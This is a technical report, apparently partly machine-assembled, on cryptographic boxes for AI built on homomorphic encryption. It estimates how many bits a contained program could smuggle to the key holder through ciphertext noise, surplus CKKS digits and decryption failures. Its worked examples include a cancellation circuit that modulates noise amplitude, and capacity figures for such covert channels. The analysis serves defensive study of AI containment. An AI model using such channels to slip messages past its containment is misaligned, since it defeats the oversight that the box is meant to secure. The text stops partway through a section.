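# How many bits a program running under homomorphic encryption can pass to the key holder through ciphertext noise, approximate outputs and decryption failures

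## What is a cryptographic box, and what does its key holder see?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the decryption key. A computer adds and multiplies ciphertexts to produce another ciphertext, which only someone with the key can decrypt. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978, and about thirty years later Craig Gentry found the first construction that works for computations of any depth. The usual purpose is privacy. In the standard application, described in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025), a client sends encrypted data to a server, the server runs a machine-learning model on it without learning the inputs or the results, and the client decrypts what comes back.

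A cryptographic box uses homomorphic encryption to contain a program that might be dangerous, such as a very capable AI system. The operator encrypts the program. An evaluator, the machine that carries out the homomorphic operations, has no key. It runs the program by applying a fixed public sequence of operations to ciphertexts, and can't tell what it is running. The key holder, the person or device with the decryption key, then decrypts the output ciphertext.

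Decrypting that output first yields the answer plus a small error, called the noise. Schemes for approximate arithmetic also leave extra low-order digits. Occasionally the noise grows too large and decryption gives the wrong answer. A program that could influence the noise, the extra digits or the failures could use them to pass the key holder information that nobody asked for. No published paper seems to work out how many bits a boxed AI program could pass this way, although cryptography and information theory already provide most of the results needed.

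### The 2010 protocol

The best-known version of the box comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. He imagines that someone has the design of a self-improving AI called Hal. Nobody can show that Hal is safe, but Hal is probably clever enough to design an AI that is "certifiably friendly", meaning that an automatic test can verify its good behaviour. Running Hal on an ordinary computer and reading only the test result may still be unsafe, because computers give off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those. Christiano therefore proposes the following.

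1. The operator encrypts Hal's code, and whatever data Hal may consult, with a public key. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but it is no use for decrypting.
2. The evaluator runs the encrypted program, well away from the private key. Whatever Hal outputs is a ciphertext too.
3. After some time the evaluator destroys Hal.
4. An arbiter, which is an automatic check that also runs under encryption, tests whether Hal's output is the code of a certifiably friendly AI. The arbiter's verdict is one encrypted bit.
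5. The key holder decrypts that bit. If it is a no, the procedure stops there.
6. If it is a yes, the evaluator runs the new AI, still encrypted, and the key holder decrypts only what that AI outputs.

The friendly AI is a bit of a distraction, as Christiano acknowledges in a note he added to the post. The same protocol works for any problem whose answer a machine can check. The arbiter checks the answer, and the key holder decrypts it only if it passes. Christiano adds that when several answers would pass, the AI gets some influence by choosing among them. This simpler version is more useful for thinking about leaks because the ciphertext that the key holder decrypts comes straight from the untrusted program.

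Much of the discussion under the post was about the arbiter. One commenter doubted that any proof technique could certify a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence. Someone replied that the friendliness test is indeed the weak point, but that the quarantine itself is secure as long as the computational assumptions hold. That is a fair defence of the quarantine as Christiano defined it, but his definition covers less than it appears to.

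### Whom the guarantee covers

He claims that an encrypted AI, run "sufficiently isolated from the private key", has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". He argues for this by contradiction.

Suppose someone encrypts either Hal or a harmless program that adds numbers, then runs it without revealing which it is. The two programs must be the same length, because encryption doesn't hide how long the code is. If running Hal changed something outside in a way that an efficient test could detect, such as by making the chip hotter or leaving a pattern in the output ciphertext, anyone could use the test to identify the encrypted program. But an encryption scheme is secure only if nobody without the key can tell encryptions of two different messages apart. So either Hal has no such effect or the scheme is broken.

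Every step of this argument assumes an observer who lacks the key. The contradiction doesn't arise for a key holder, who can decrypt and so can tell an encryption of Hal from an encryption of an adding machine. Even if the output ciphertext carried an entire hidden message to the key holder, that would not violate any theorem about FHE security.

Christiano notes that a computation involving the key could leak it through radiation. He suggests doing those steps on a quantum computer, or destroying the key and using another cryptographic tool to reveal the final message. These measures stop the program from getting the key, but they don't limit what a ciphertext can contain when the key holder deliberately decrypts it.

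Cryptographers treat protection against the key holder as a separate property. *Rate-1 Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, by Chardouvelis, Döttling and Malavolta, describes secure function evaluation, in which Alice, the key holder, publishes an encrypted input m, Bob has a circuit C, and Bob's single message reveals C(m) to Alice "and nothing more". Ensuring that the message reveals nothing more is the hard part. In an FHE scheme, the corresponding property is called circuit privacy, which means that the output ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result, even to someone who can decrypt it. An FHE scheme can hide data from the evaluator and still lack circuit privacy.

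The question of hidden bits arises only when the key holder receives the output ciphertext, the arbiter's verdict and nothing else, while the evaluator keeps or destroys the rest. A key holder who also had the encrypted program could decrypt it and read it, including its memory, and could do the same with the intermediate ciphertexts of the run. Public-key encryption makes it possible to keep these from the key holder, since the person who encrypts the program doesn't have to be the person who can decrypt it.

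### Later versions of the box

Later proposals have mostly tried to strengthen the box's secrecy against the evaluator. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, December 2023) aimed to remove the computational assumptions. It relied on a quantum encryption scheme by Min Liang that supposedly hid everything from the evaluator, even one with unlimited computing power, and slowed programs down at most threefold. About four months later, *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2024) reported a flaw in Liang's scheme. One of the basic quantum gates flips a bit only if a second bit is 1, and the ciphertext stayed the same whenever that second bit was 0, so an evaluator could learn about the second bit by comparing the ciphertext before and after the gate. Terrisse's repair covers a family of gates too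 small for general computation.

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* (2024) argues that the burden of boxing is huge relative to its benefits, and that success would concentrate power in whoever controls the box. The current version of the post puts the slowdown from FHE at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will train or run a frontier AI system this way soon. The slowdown does not affect the leak, though, because a ciphertext contains noise whether it took a second or a year to compute.

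The most recent proposal, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, July 2026), replaces FHE with secure multi-party computation, a technique developed in the 1980s. The owner splits the encoded program into at least three shares, each of which looks like random numbers on its own. Three parties compute on their shares, exchanging messages, and the owner recombines the results. This requires no computational assumption, but the parties must follow the protocol and not pool their shares. Terrisse ran Conway's Game of Life this way at about a third of its normal speed, and recommends keeping the three computers at least a kilometre apart to prevent accidental leaks between them. The 2024 post found that multi-party computation made the burden worse, but this does not really conflict with Terrisse's proposal, because the post added it on top of FHE to spread control over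 the box.

The 2026 version is better for the recipient, though Terrisse hardly mentions this. It uses a definition of secure computation under which whoever sees the revealed value should learn only the result and what follows from it. Christiano's guarantee doesn't include this requirement. The arithmetic in the 2026 version is also exact, so a program can't hide information in noise. It can still hide information in the answer, which the recipient reads in full. A box built on FHE has to guard against leaks through both the answer and the noise.

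### The number that decryption yields

The main FHE schemes today rest on a problem called learning with errors. The secret key is a list of numbers, s. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b), where a is a list of random numbers of the same length and b is a single number. All arithmetic is modulo some number q, so that it wraps round like a clock, and the message m is one of t possible values, 0 to t − 1. To encrypt m, one picks a small random error e and computes

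b = a·s + (q/t)·m + e (mod q),

where a·s means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Someone who knows s can subtract a·s again:

b − a·s = (q/t)·m + e (mod q).

*Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (Ajorian and Biçer, 2026) calls this number the phase. It is the message m multiplied by q/t, plus the noise e. Decoding divides the phase by q/t and rounds to the nearest whole number, which recovers m as long as the noise is smaller than half of q/t.

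This toy example uses invented numbers that are far too small to be secure. Let q = 64 and t = 4, so the scaling factor is 16 and the message can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Let the key be s = (1, 0, 1). To encrypt m = 2, we use a = (23, 41, 50) and e = 3. Then a·s = 23 + 50 = 73, which is 9 modulo 64, and b = 9 + 32 + 3 = 44. The ciphertext is (23, 41, 50) together with 44.

The key holder computes the phase, 44 − 73 = −29, which is 35 modulo 64. Dividing by 16 gives 2.19, which rounds to 2, the right message. The key holder can also subtract 2 × 16 = 32 from the phase to get 3, exactly the noise added during encryption. Ordinary decryption software discards this noise when it rounds, but nothing in the mathematics removes it before then.

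If the noise had been −3, the phase would have been 29, and 29/16 = 1.81 also rounds to 2. Any noise from −7 to 7 gives the same message, so a key holder can tell these fifteen cases apart only by looking at the phase instead of the decoded message. At a noise of 9, the phase is 41, and 41/16 = 2.56 rounds to 3, which is a decryption failure. Designers choose the noise small enough that failures are extremely rare.

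The noise makes the key hard to recover. Without it, anyone who knew or guessed the message in a ciphertext would learn one linear equation in the unknown key, and a few hundred or a few thousand such equations would be enough to solve for the key by school algebra.

The noise also changes as the evaluator works. Adding two ciphertexts entry by entry adds both their messages and their noises. Suppose a second toy ciphertext has a = (5, 60, 12), message 1 and noise −2, which makes b = 31. Adding it to the first gives the list (28, 37, 62) and b = 11. The phase of the sum is 11 − 90 = −79, or 49 modulo 64. Since 49 = 3·16 + 1, the messages have added up to 3 and the noises to 1. Multiplication makes noise grow faster and in a more complicated way. The noise that reaches the key holder therefore depends on the whole computation.

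In Christiano's protocol, the key holder first decrypts the arbiter's verdict. The verdict is a one-bit message, but it arrives as a ciphertext whose phase, in the toy scheme, is a number from 0 to 63. Even when the verdict is a refusal, a key holder who keeps the raw phase sees the noise as well as the bit.

Ajorian and Biçer sort today's schemes into three families, which handle noise slightly differently. TFHE and the related FHEW evaluate logic gates on single bits, usually refreshing the ciphertext at each gate by bootstrapping, which means decrypting it under encryption to get a new ciphertext with less noise. BFV and BGV do exact modular arithmetic on whole numbers and can pack many of them into one ciphertext. CKKS does approximate arithmetic on real or complex numbers and doesn't separate the noise from the message, so the noise appears as an error in the last digits of the result.

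In BFV the phase has the same form as in the toy example, except that the message and noise are polynomials, which are long lists of coefficients. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) gives the same condition for correct decryption, an error below half the scaling factor. Each coefficient of the phase has its own noise, so a single ciphertext can give the key holder thousands of noise values. BGV reverses the order, with the message at the bottom of the phase and the noise, multiplied by t, above it, and the key holder can recover the noise just as easily.

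### How to measure a leak

A covert channel is a path that carries information though nobody intended it for communication. If a program could make the noise positive for yes and negative for no, the sign of the noise would be a covert channel from the program to the key holder. Whether an encrypted program can control its noise at all is a separate, difficult question. Measuring how much information such a channel carries requires three ideas from probability, which can be explained with a coin.

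Suppose a program holds a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the key holder sees the result of one coin flip. The program can flip a coin that lands heads 75% of the time to send a 1, or a coin that lands heads 25% of the time to send a 0.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which seeing the coin reduces the key holder's uncertainty about the secret. Before the toss, the uncertainty is one bit. After heads, the key holder gives 1 a probability of 75%, and by Shannon's formula the remaining uncertainty is −0.75·log₂ 0.75 − 0.25·log₂ 0.25, or 0.81 bits. Tails leaves the same amount, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. Terrisse gives an example in which it is exactly zero. Someone tosses a fair coin in private and flips the secret bit if the coin comes up heads. A person who sees only the resulting bit learns nothing about the secret, however they analyze it.

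Capacity is the largest mutual information per use that a sender can get by choosing how often to send each signal. Shannon proved that, with suitable error-correcting codes, long messages can be sent at rates arbitrarily close to capacity with arbitrarily few errors. For the 75/25 coins the capacity is also 0.19 bits per flip, so a long message would need slightly more than five flips for each bit of text.

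The statistical distance between the two coins is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes, which here is half of (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. It runs from 0 for identical coins to 1 for coins that never give the same result, and it limits how well any observer can tell them apart from a single flip. A blind guess is right with probability 1/2. The best possible guess is right with probability 1/2 plus half the statistical distance, or 75% here. Unlike the security of the encryption itself, this limit holds against observers with unlimited computing power.

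These figures and those in the table are this report's own calculations from the standard formulas. They assume that successive flips are independent and that the program picks a coin afresh each time.

| Chance of heads, coin for 1 / coin for 0 | Statistical distance | Best guess from one flip | Capacity per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 100% right | 1 bit |
| 75% / 25% | 0.5 | 75% right | 0.19 bits |
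| 51% / 49% | 0.02 | 51% right | 0.0003 bits |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 50% right | 0 bits |

From the second row to the third, the distance shrinks by a factor of 25 and the capacity by a factor of about 650, which is roughly 25 squared. For coins like these, a small distance therefore means a very small but nonzero number of bits per use. At 51 against 49, a sender needs about 3,500 flips per bit. That is hopeless if the box releases a single bit-sized ciphertext, but much less so if it releases thousands of noise values at a time, day after day.

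Capacity is also an upper bound, because reaching it requires the sender and receiver to have agreed on a code and the receiver to be looking for the message. A key holder whose software discards the noise receives no bits through it. Someone who planted the program and can read the raw phases could receive close to the full capacity.

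## Can a program that is itself encrypted influence the noise?

An encrypted program can influence the noise, but only indirectly. It determines which values the evaluator computes with, and in some schemes those values affect how large the noise becomes. It can't set the noise to an exact value. Other parts of the system have much more control over the noise, and most research on circuit privacy concerns one of those parts, so its results don't automatically apply to the encrypted program.

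### Three senders and two receivers

In Christiano's box the program is data, so it decides only what numbers the ciphertexts contain, not which operations the evaluator applies to them.

Circuit privacy usually concerns an unencrypted program, such as a neural network that a server's owner wants to keep secret while running it on a client's encrypted data. Such a program is the sequence of operations the server performs, so it can change the noise by using different operations. *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost For Free* (Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in which the key holder has three encryptions of zero and the server adds two of them. Any two sum to an encryption of zero, but the error in the result is the sum of their errors. If the three errors are 3, −2 and 5, the possible sums are 1, 8 and 3, so the key holder can tell which pair the server used.

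An unencrypted program can also multiply a ciphertext by a public number n. This multiplies the variance of the noise by n², according to the documentation of a TFHE library (Docs.rs, *concrete_lib 0.1.5*), so the typical error grows by a factor of n. Such a program leaks information even when nobody intends it to. *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Kluczniak and Santato, 2025) points out that the size of the error can reveal how large the circuit was. Computing a power of x by repeated multiplication also leaves a different error from computing it by a shortcut.

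Untrusted software that handles the ciphertexts can change the noise directly, without the key. The first toy ciphertext ended in the number 44 and had a noise of 3. Adding 2 to that number makes it 46 and raises the noise to 5. The software doesn't know the original noise, but it can first refresh the ciphertext so that the noise is −1, 0 or 1. If it then adds −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6, the key holder can always tell which number it added. The software also can't read the encrypted program's secrets, but it can add a scaled-down copy of an encrypted secret to the output, and the key holder will find that copy in the noise.

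The evaluator can also ignore the agreed circuit, so a cryptographic box makes sense only if the evaluator is honest. Ahmed, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *mmFHE* that a malicious cloud could run a different computation and return a result the client never authorized, and the client would decrypt it unknowingly.

What the key holder learns also depends on the decryption software. Decoding removes the noise in TFHE, BFV and BGV, but CKKS has no such step. The CKKS decryption function that Kluczniak and Santato give returns the phase, so anyone who sees the result in full also sees the noise.

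The table lists the channels for each combination. "Surplus digits" are the low-order digits of a CKKS result that the user does not need.

| Sender | Key holder sees only the decoded output | Key holder reads the raw phase |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted program | The answer; surplus digits and noise in CKKS; decryption failures, if it can make the noise large enough | The same, plus the noise in exact schemes, which it can influence but not set |
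| Program run in the clear | The answer; surplus digits and noise in CKKS; decryption failures, which it can cause by piling up operations | The same, plus the noise in exact schemes, which depends on its operations |
| Untrusted ciphertext software | Any answer it can compute under encryption; surplus digits and noise in CKKS; decryption failures at will | The same, plus any number it writes into the noise |

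### How values reach the noise

Suppose the evaluator multiplies two CKKS ciphertexts. Their phases are m₀ + e₀ and m₁ + e₁, so ordinary algebra gives

(m₀ + e₀)(m₁ + e₁) = m₀·m₁ + m₀·e₁ + m₁·e₀ + e₀·e₁.

The first term on the right is the product that the program wanted, and the rest is error. Multiplication also makes the ciphertext longer, and the step that shortens it again adds a small error of its own, e_mult. The total error is therefore, as Kluczniak and Santato state it,

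m₀·e₁ + m₁·e₀ + e₀·e₁ + e_mult.

Multiplying two ciphertexts scales each one's noise by the other's message. If m₀ becomes a thousand times larger, so does the term m₀·e₁. Adding them has no such effect, because the error of the sum is e₀ + e₁.

The noise in BFV depends much less on the message values. If the phase wraps round q a total of k times to land in its range, multiplication scales the other ciphertext's noise by about m + t·k, where the message m is between 0 and t − 1 and k can be negative. In the earlier toy example, the phase wrapped once, when −29 became 35. For a key with a few thousand nonzero entries, each 1 or −1, the size of k is typically around ten or more, so the choice of m makes little difference. This estimate is this report's own and assumes that the ciphertext's entries behave like random numbers.

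Exact schemes can have another weakness in operations that select between ciphertexts. GSW, a scheme whose multiplication TFHE uses for bootstrapping, can use an encrypted bit to select one of two ciphertexts. Bourse and colleagues' formula for this operation shows that the output is the selected ciphertext plus an encryption of zero, so it includes the selected ciphertext's noise. Suppose an encrypted program has stored the number 5 twice, once as a fresh ciphertext and once as the noisier result of a long chain of additions. When the program reads a 5 from memory, a secret bit can decide which copy it gets, which changes the noise but not the message. A general-purpose machine running under encryption has to select from memory constantly, so a program would have many chances to do this.

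### A signal that cancels out of the answer

In CKKS two multiplications are enough. Suppose a program's answer is 7, and it also wants to pass on one secret bit. Its data include the number 1 twice, in separate ciphertexts x and x′. The fixed circuit computes

answer + u·x − u·x′,

where u is a value that the program worked out earlier. It sets u to 0 to signal 0 and to 1 to signal 1. Since x and x′ are both 1, the two products cancel and the answer is 7 either way.

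The errors don't cancel. Applying the formula to both products and subtracting leaves

(u + e_u)·(e_x − e_x′) + (e_mult − e_mult′),

so u multiplies the difference between the errors of the two 1s.

CKKS stores decimals as whole numbers by multiplying them by a scaling factor. With a scaling factor of 1,000, the number 1 becomes 1,000, and the product of two stored numbers has a scaling factor of 1,000,000. In this example, the errors are 1 for u, 2 for x and −1 for x′, the two multiplications add errors of 1 and −2, and the answer is stored as 7,000,000 with an error of 3.

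If u is 1, the products are 1,001 × 1,002 + 1 = 1,003,003 and 1,001 × 999 − 2 = 999,997. They differ by 3,006, and the phase of the output is 7,003,009, which decodes to 7.003009. If u is 0, the products are 1,003 and 997, and the output decodes to 7.000009. The error is more than 300 times larger when u is 1.

The next table repeats the calculation for other errors in x and x′, keeping everything else the same. All these numbers are invented and far too small for a secure scheme.

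| e_x − e_x′ | Output when u = 0 | Output when u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.000009 | 7.003009 |
| −3 | 7.000003 | 6.997003 |
| 0 | 7.000006 | 7.000006 |

Real CKKS also divides the phase by the scaling factor after a multiplication, which adds a rounding error. This error could hide a small signal, so a program might need a larger u, such as 50.

Subtracting x′ from x produces an encryption of zero, and any other encrypted zero would work as well. In a neural network with encrypted weights, the program can use any weight that equals zero. It makes the value multiplied by that weight large or small. The product is zero either way, but its error is larger when the value is larger.

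Kluczniak and Santato use a similar trick with unencrypted programs. The circuits x² and x² + B·x − B² both return B² when x = B. If the input has an error e, the first circuit's output has an error of about 2B·e and the second's about 3B·e, so a key holder who knows e can compute both and see which is closer to the actual error. Their security definition gives the key holder all the randomness used to make the key and encrypt the inputs, so e is easy to find. They also argue that encrypting the circuit would hardly reduce the extra noise needed to hide it.

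### Why the program can't choose the noise

The program controls the column of the table, but the row depends on the errors in x and x′, which the operator's software drew at random when it encrypted the program. When the two errors are equal, the signal disappears. A program can therefore make the noise larger, but it cannot predict the noise's sign or exactly how much the noise will change. The key holder has to look at the spread of many noise values, and how much information they could carry is a separate calculation.

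If the program had the difference between the errors, which is 3, it could choose u to put the total close to any multiple of 3. But it would need the key to find the errors from the ciphertexts. In BFV, BGV and TFHE, it can't calculate the errors under encryption either, as long as decryption stays correct, because every value it computes depends only on messages.

This protection can fail if the person who plants the program also encrypts it. That person could pick the errors in advance and write them into the program as ordinary data. It would be safer for the operator to receive the finished program and then encrypt it with fresh randomness.

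In CKKS, the noise is part of the value. When the circuit subtracts x′ from x, the result is the difference between their errors, which later operations treat like any other number. A program could magnify this difference and make the rest of its calculation depend on it. But it can signal more directly than through the size of the noise by using the surplus digits of its answer, for example by adding 0.003.

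### What bootstrapping does to earlier noise

In TFHE, noise from earlier steps doesn't usually reach the key holder because bootstrapping resets it, as *Security and cryptography* explains in the documentation for Zama's TFHE library. *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice* (Kluczniak, 2024) describes how this works. The evaluator uses an evaluation key, which includes encryptions of the entries of the secret key s. The simplified procedure for a ciphertext (a, b) is as follows.

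1. The evaluator sets up a lookup table as the coefficients of an encrypted polynomial, with one position for each possible phase.
2. It rotates the table by b positions.
3. For each entry aᵢ of the list a, it rotates the table back by aᵢ·sᵢ positions. It does this with the encryption of sᵢ, without learning sᵢ.
4. The table has now turned by b − a·s in total, which is the phase. The evaluator extracts the entry at the front of the table as a new ciphertext.

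The table repeats each entry many times in a row. *Improved PBS with Larger Precision in TFHE* explains that this repetition removes the noise of the input. In the toy scheme, positions 25 to 39 would all contain the entry for message 2, so a phase of 35 (noise 3) and a phase of 29 (noise −3) lead to the same entry.

The new ciphertext has noise too, but it comes from the evaluation key and from approximations in the procedure. Engineers can reduce it without knowing anything about the program. De Ruijter, D'Anvers and Verbauwhede (2025) cut its variance by up to half by removing the mean term from the noise equations.

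The main paper on the scheme, *TFHE*, describes the output noise as independent of the input noise. This makes it harder for a program to signal by choosing between a noisier and a less noisy copy of a number, because the next bootstrapping gives both copies noise of about the same size. If the evaluator bootstraps after every gate, the key holder sees noise from the last bootstrapping and any operations after it.

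"Independent" is slightly too strong, though, because the output noise still depends on the input ciphertext in a scrambled way. Kluczniak notes that the input ciphertext and the evaluation key completely determine the output ciphertext. Standard TFHE bootstrapping uses no fresh randomness, so repeating it on the same ciphertext gives the same noise. Changing a single number in the input ciphertext can change the output noise, even if the message stays the same.

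An encrypted program would struggle to exploit this, because it can't see the numbers in its own ciphertexts and so can't predict what noise they will produce. A key holder who also had the evaluation key and a few candidate input ciphertexts could exploit it by bootstrapping each candidate and checking which one gives the output that came out of the box. This is one more reason to keep the intermediate ciphertexts away from the key holder. Randomized forms of bootstrapping are meant to hide what the evaluator computed, even from a key holder. *Error-Simulatable Sanitization for TFHE and Applications* (Smart and Walter, 2025) analyzes one such form.

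Earlier noise also matters if it is large enough to push the phase outside the run of identical entries. Bootstrapping then returns the wrong entry, and the resulting ciphertext looks clean but encrypts the wrong message.

In CKKS, by contrast, bootstrapping lets the evaluator perform more multiplications but leaves the old error in the value, because the scheme has no way to separate that error from the correct digits. The evaluator therefore can't rely on bootstrapping to erase a signal.

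### Does a fixed circuit make the noise the same for every input?

Ahmed and colleagues present mmFHE, a system that processes encrypted radar data in CKKS to measure heart rate and breathing or to recognize gestures. They worry that in a circuit with branches, the noise could reveal which branch the computation took. Since mmFHE always performs the same operations, they conclude that "noise growth is identical for all inputs at every ciphertext level", and that an adversary who analyzes the noise learns nothing beyond the public parameters. If this were right, an encrypted program in the box would have no influence on the noise either, because the box also uses a fixed circuit.

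The argument holds for a bound on the noise. Kluczniak and Santato define a function that computes such a bound from the circuit, limits on the input errors and, for CKKS, an assumed maximum message size. None of these depends on the actual messages, so the bound doesn't either.

The noise itself can be very different. Take a circuit that computes x³ for values of x up to about 1,000. If x has a small error e, the error in the result is approximately 3x²·e. For x = 1 that is 3e, and for x = 1,000 it is 3,000,000e. The circuit performs the same two multiplications both times, and the same bound covers both. (The smaller terms in the formula, including e_mult, would narrow the gap in practice.)

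Measurements in the mmFHE paper also support this. Ahmed and colleagues compared the encrypted calculation with an unencrypted one after each stage. The mean squared error was 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ after the first stage, which adds up the energy of the radar signal, and 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ after the second, which squares those energies. The typical error had therefore grown more than ten thousandfold. According to Ahmed and colleagues, squaring large values increases the error, and it falls again when a later stage scales the values down. They write that "absolute CKKS error scales with output magnitude", but the magnitude depends on the input.

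It is unclear how much the error varies from one person or gesture to another, because they averaged over three recordings for each application and didn't compare inputs. A rough calculation suggests that it could vary a lot. The energy is the square of the signal's amplitude, and the second stage squares it again, so the result grows with the fourth power of the amplitude. By the same reasoning as for x³, its error grows with the third power. Doubling the amplitude would make the error about eight times larger, if the initial noise stays the same and the smaller terms are negligible. The radar device normalizes the data before encrypting them, which should reduce these differences considerably.

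For mmFHE the mistake does little harm, because the cloud can't measure the noise without the key, and the client, who has the key, already owns the radar data. But when encryption is used to box a program, the key holder is supposed to learn only the answer, so showing that the circuit never branches isn't enough to rule out a signal in the noise.

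## How many bits fit in the noise of one ciphertext?

Software that can write the noise directly could hide about 1.3 million bits in a single BFV ciphertext of ordinary size. An encrypted program that can only make the noise larger or smaller could send about 8 bits if it sets one noise level for the whole ciphertext, and perhaps 10,000 if it can set a separate level for every number packed inside. These figures are this report's calculations, and they assume that the key holder keeps the raw phase and knows what to look for in it.

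### Writing the noise directly

Since an exact scheme tolerates any noise below half the scaling factor q/t, the noise can take about q/t different values without changing the answer, and a sender who can pick any of them sends log₂(q/t) bits. In the toy scheme, q/t is 16, which gives 4 bits. (The fifteen safe values from −7 to 7 give slightly less, but the difference vanishes at realistic sizes.)

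For a BFV ciphertext with N coefficients, the limit is N·log₂(q/t) bits. Take N = 8,192, q about 2¹⁷⁴ and t about 2¹⁷. Each coefficient then has room for 174 − 17 = 157 bits, and the ciphertext has room for

157 × 8,192 = 1,286,144 bits.

That is about 160 kB, or roughly 27,000 words of plain English text. The answer takes up 17 bits per coefficient, so the noise can hold nine times as much.

These parameters are realistic. Microsoft's FHE library, SEAL, allows a modulus of at most 218 bits when N is 8,192, according to Rust Digger's *1 BFV Basics*, a copy of one of the library's example files. The modulus is a product of several primes. According to a second example file, which Nguyen reproduces, SEAL uses the last prime for auxiliary keys and leaves it out of the ciphertexts. If that prime has 44 bits, 174 bits remain for the ciphertexts.

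The system in *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar result. It uses BFV to search a company's database without showing the company the query or showing the client the database. One of its parameter sets has N = 8,192, a 218-bit modulus and t = 4,079,617 (about 2²²). The ciphertexts are 384 kB and the public keys 512 kB, which suggests that the ciphertexts use only three quarters of the modulus, or about 164 bits. The limit would then be 142 bits per coefficient and nearly 1.2 million bits per ciphertext.

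Software that returns a genuine answer can write slightly fewer bits, because the ciphertext already contains some noise. The SEAL manual (Microsoft, 2017) defines the noise budget of a ciphertext as −log₂(2ν), where ν is the invariant noise, the quantity that decryption has to round away. In a ciphertext that decrypts correctly, ν is at most 1/2. Engineers use the noise budget to check how much more computation a ciphertext can take, but it is also roughly the number of bits per coefficient that untrusted software can still write.

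To see why, suppose the existing noise ranges from −E to E. The software has to space its signals about 2E apart for the key holder to tell them apart, so about (q/t)/(2E) signals fit into the available range. Since ν is E divided by q/t, this equals 1/(2ν), and its logarithm is the noise budget. A ciphertext with 100 bits of budget left could therefore carry about 819,000 hidden bits.

These counts cover only the phase. The key holder also receives the random-looking half of the ciphertext. Dishonest software, but not an encrypted program, could write bits in that half too.

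In TFHE, an output ciphertext normally has a single phase instead of thousands. Zama's library stores it as a 32-bit or 64-bit number, with the message in the highest bits and the noise in the lowest. The default settings in Zama's *Cryptographic parameters* reserve 2 bits for the message and 2 for carries, which are the overflow from additions. One more bit at the top is padding, so a 64-bit phase has at most 64 − 5 = 59 bits left for the noise.

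The decoding condition confirms this. *Achieving 128 bits of Security on the Optalysys Accelerator for TFHE* gives the largest safe noise as 1/(2·2^π·p) of the full range, where π is the number of padding bits and p the number of possible plaintexts. With one padding bit and 4 × 4 = 16 plaintexts, this is 1/64 of 2⁶⁴, or 2⁵⁸. The noise can be positive or negative, so it has about 2⁵⁹ possible values.

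Ordinary noise already fills much of this space. An example in *TFHE Public-Key Encryption Revisited* has the same 64-bit modulus and encryption noise with a standard deviation of 2³⁹. A signal added to such noise could carry about 59 − 39 − 2 = 18 bits, where the 2 allows for the spread of a bell curve. Noise after a computation can be larger, which would leave room for fewer bits.

Even so, the phase could contain far more than the key holder asked for. If the arbiter's verdict arrives in one TFHE ciphertext, the key holder wants one bit, and the noise could hold up to 59. A text answer of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits per character and 2 bits per ciphertext, needs 4,000 ciphertexts. Their noise could hold up to 236,000 bits, or about 30 kB.

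### One amplitude for the whole ciphertext

An encrypted program can't write any of these values. It can at best multiply unknown random errors by a number it chooses, as in the CKKS example, where u multiplied the difference between the errors of two encrypted 1s.

Suppose the key holder obtains 8,192 noise values from one ciphertext, each drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The program chooses the curve's width, or noise amplitude, and can make the widest curve 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as wide as the narrowest. The key holder knows this range and the narrowest width in advance, but not the individual draws.

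The key holder can estimate the amplitude by squaring the noise values, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For N values from a bell curve, the average of the squares has a typical relative error of √(2/N). Taking the square root halves that error to 1/√(2N), which is 1/128, or about 0.8%, when N = 8,192.

Because the error is a fixed percentage of the amplitude, the logarithm of the amplitude is easier to work with. The natural logarithm of 65,536 is 11.09, so the program picks a point on a line 11.09 units long, and the key holder can locate it with a typical error of 1/128 anywhere on the line. When there are many noise values, the program passes the most bits by using all parts of the line equally often.

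The information sent is the key holder's uncertainty about the point before seeing the noise minus the uncertainty afterwards. By Shannon's formulas, a point anywhere on a line of length L has an uncertainty of log₂ L, and a bell-shaped error with standard deviation s has an uncertainty of log₂(s·√(2πe)), where e is 2.718. Subtracting gives

log₂(11.09 × 128 / 4.13) = log₂ 343 = 8.4 bits.

For an amplitude range R and N noise values, the general formula is

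log₂(ln R · √(N/(πe))).

A real program could get close to this without elaborate coding. It could divide the range into 237 noise levels, each about 5% higher than the one before, and send 7.9 bits by choosing one. Neighbouring levels would be six standard errors apart, so the key holder would pick the wrong one about once in 370 tries.

The result depends little on the assumptions. Squaring the amplitude range, from 2¹⁶ to 2³², adds one bit, and so does using four times as many noise values. Even if the program could vary the amplitude by a factor of 2¹⁴⁰, which would use up most of the room for noise in the BFV example, it would send only 11.6 bits.

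The range of 2¹⁶ is a guess, and it is too large for most boxes. It would suit a CKKS circuit that multiplies an encrypted zero by a 16-bit value while the other errors stay small. In BFV, where the message hardly affects the noise amplitude, a program may only be able to choose between a low-noise and a high-noise copy of the same number. With two amplitudes, it can send at most one bit per choice.

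In CKKS, separating the noise from the answer requires knowing the exact answer. This is easy if part of the ciphertext should contain only zeros, or if the answer is a whole number, since everything after the decimal point is then error.

### A separate amplitude for every slot

CKKS can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, each in its own slot, and multiply all of them at once. In the cancellation circuit, u can therefore be a list of numbers that sets a different amplitude in each slot. This lets the program send many signals instead of one, but each signal becomes much harder to read.

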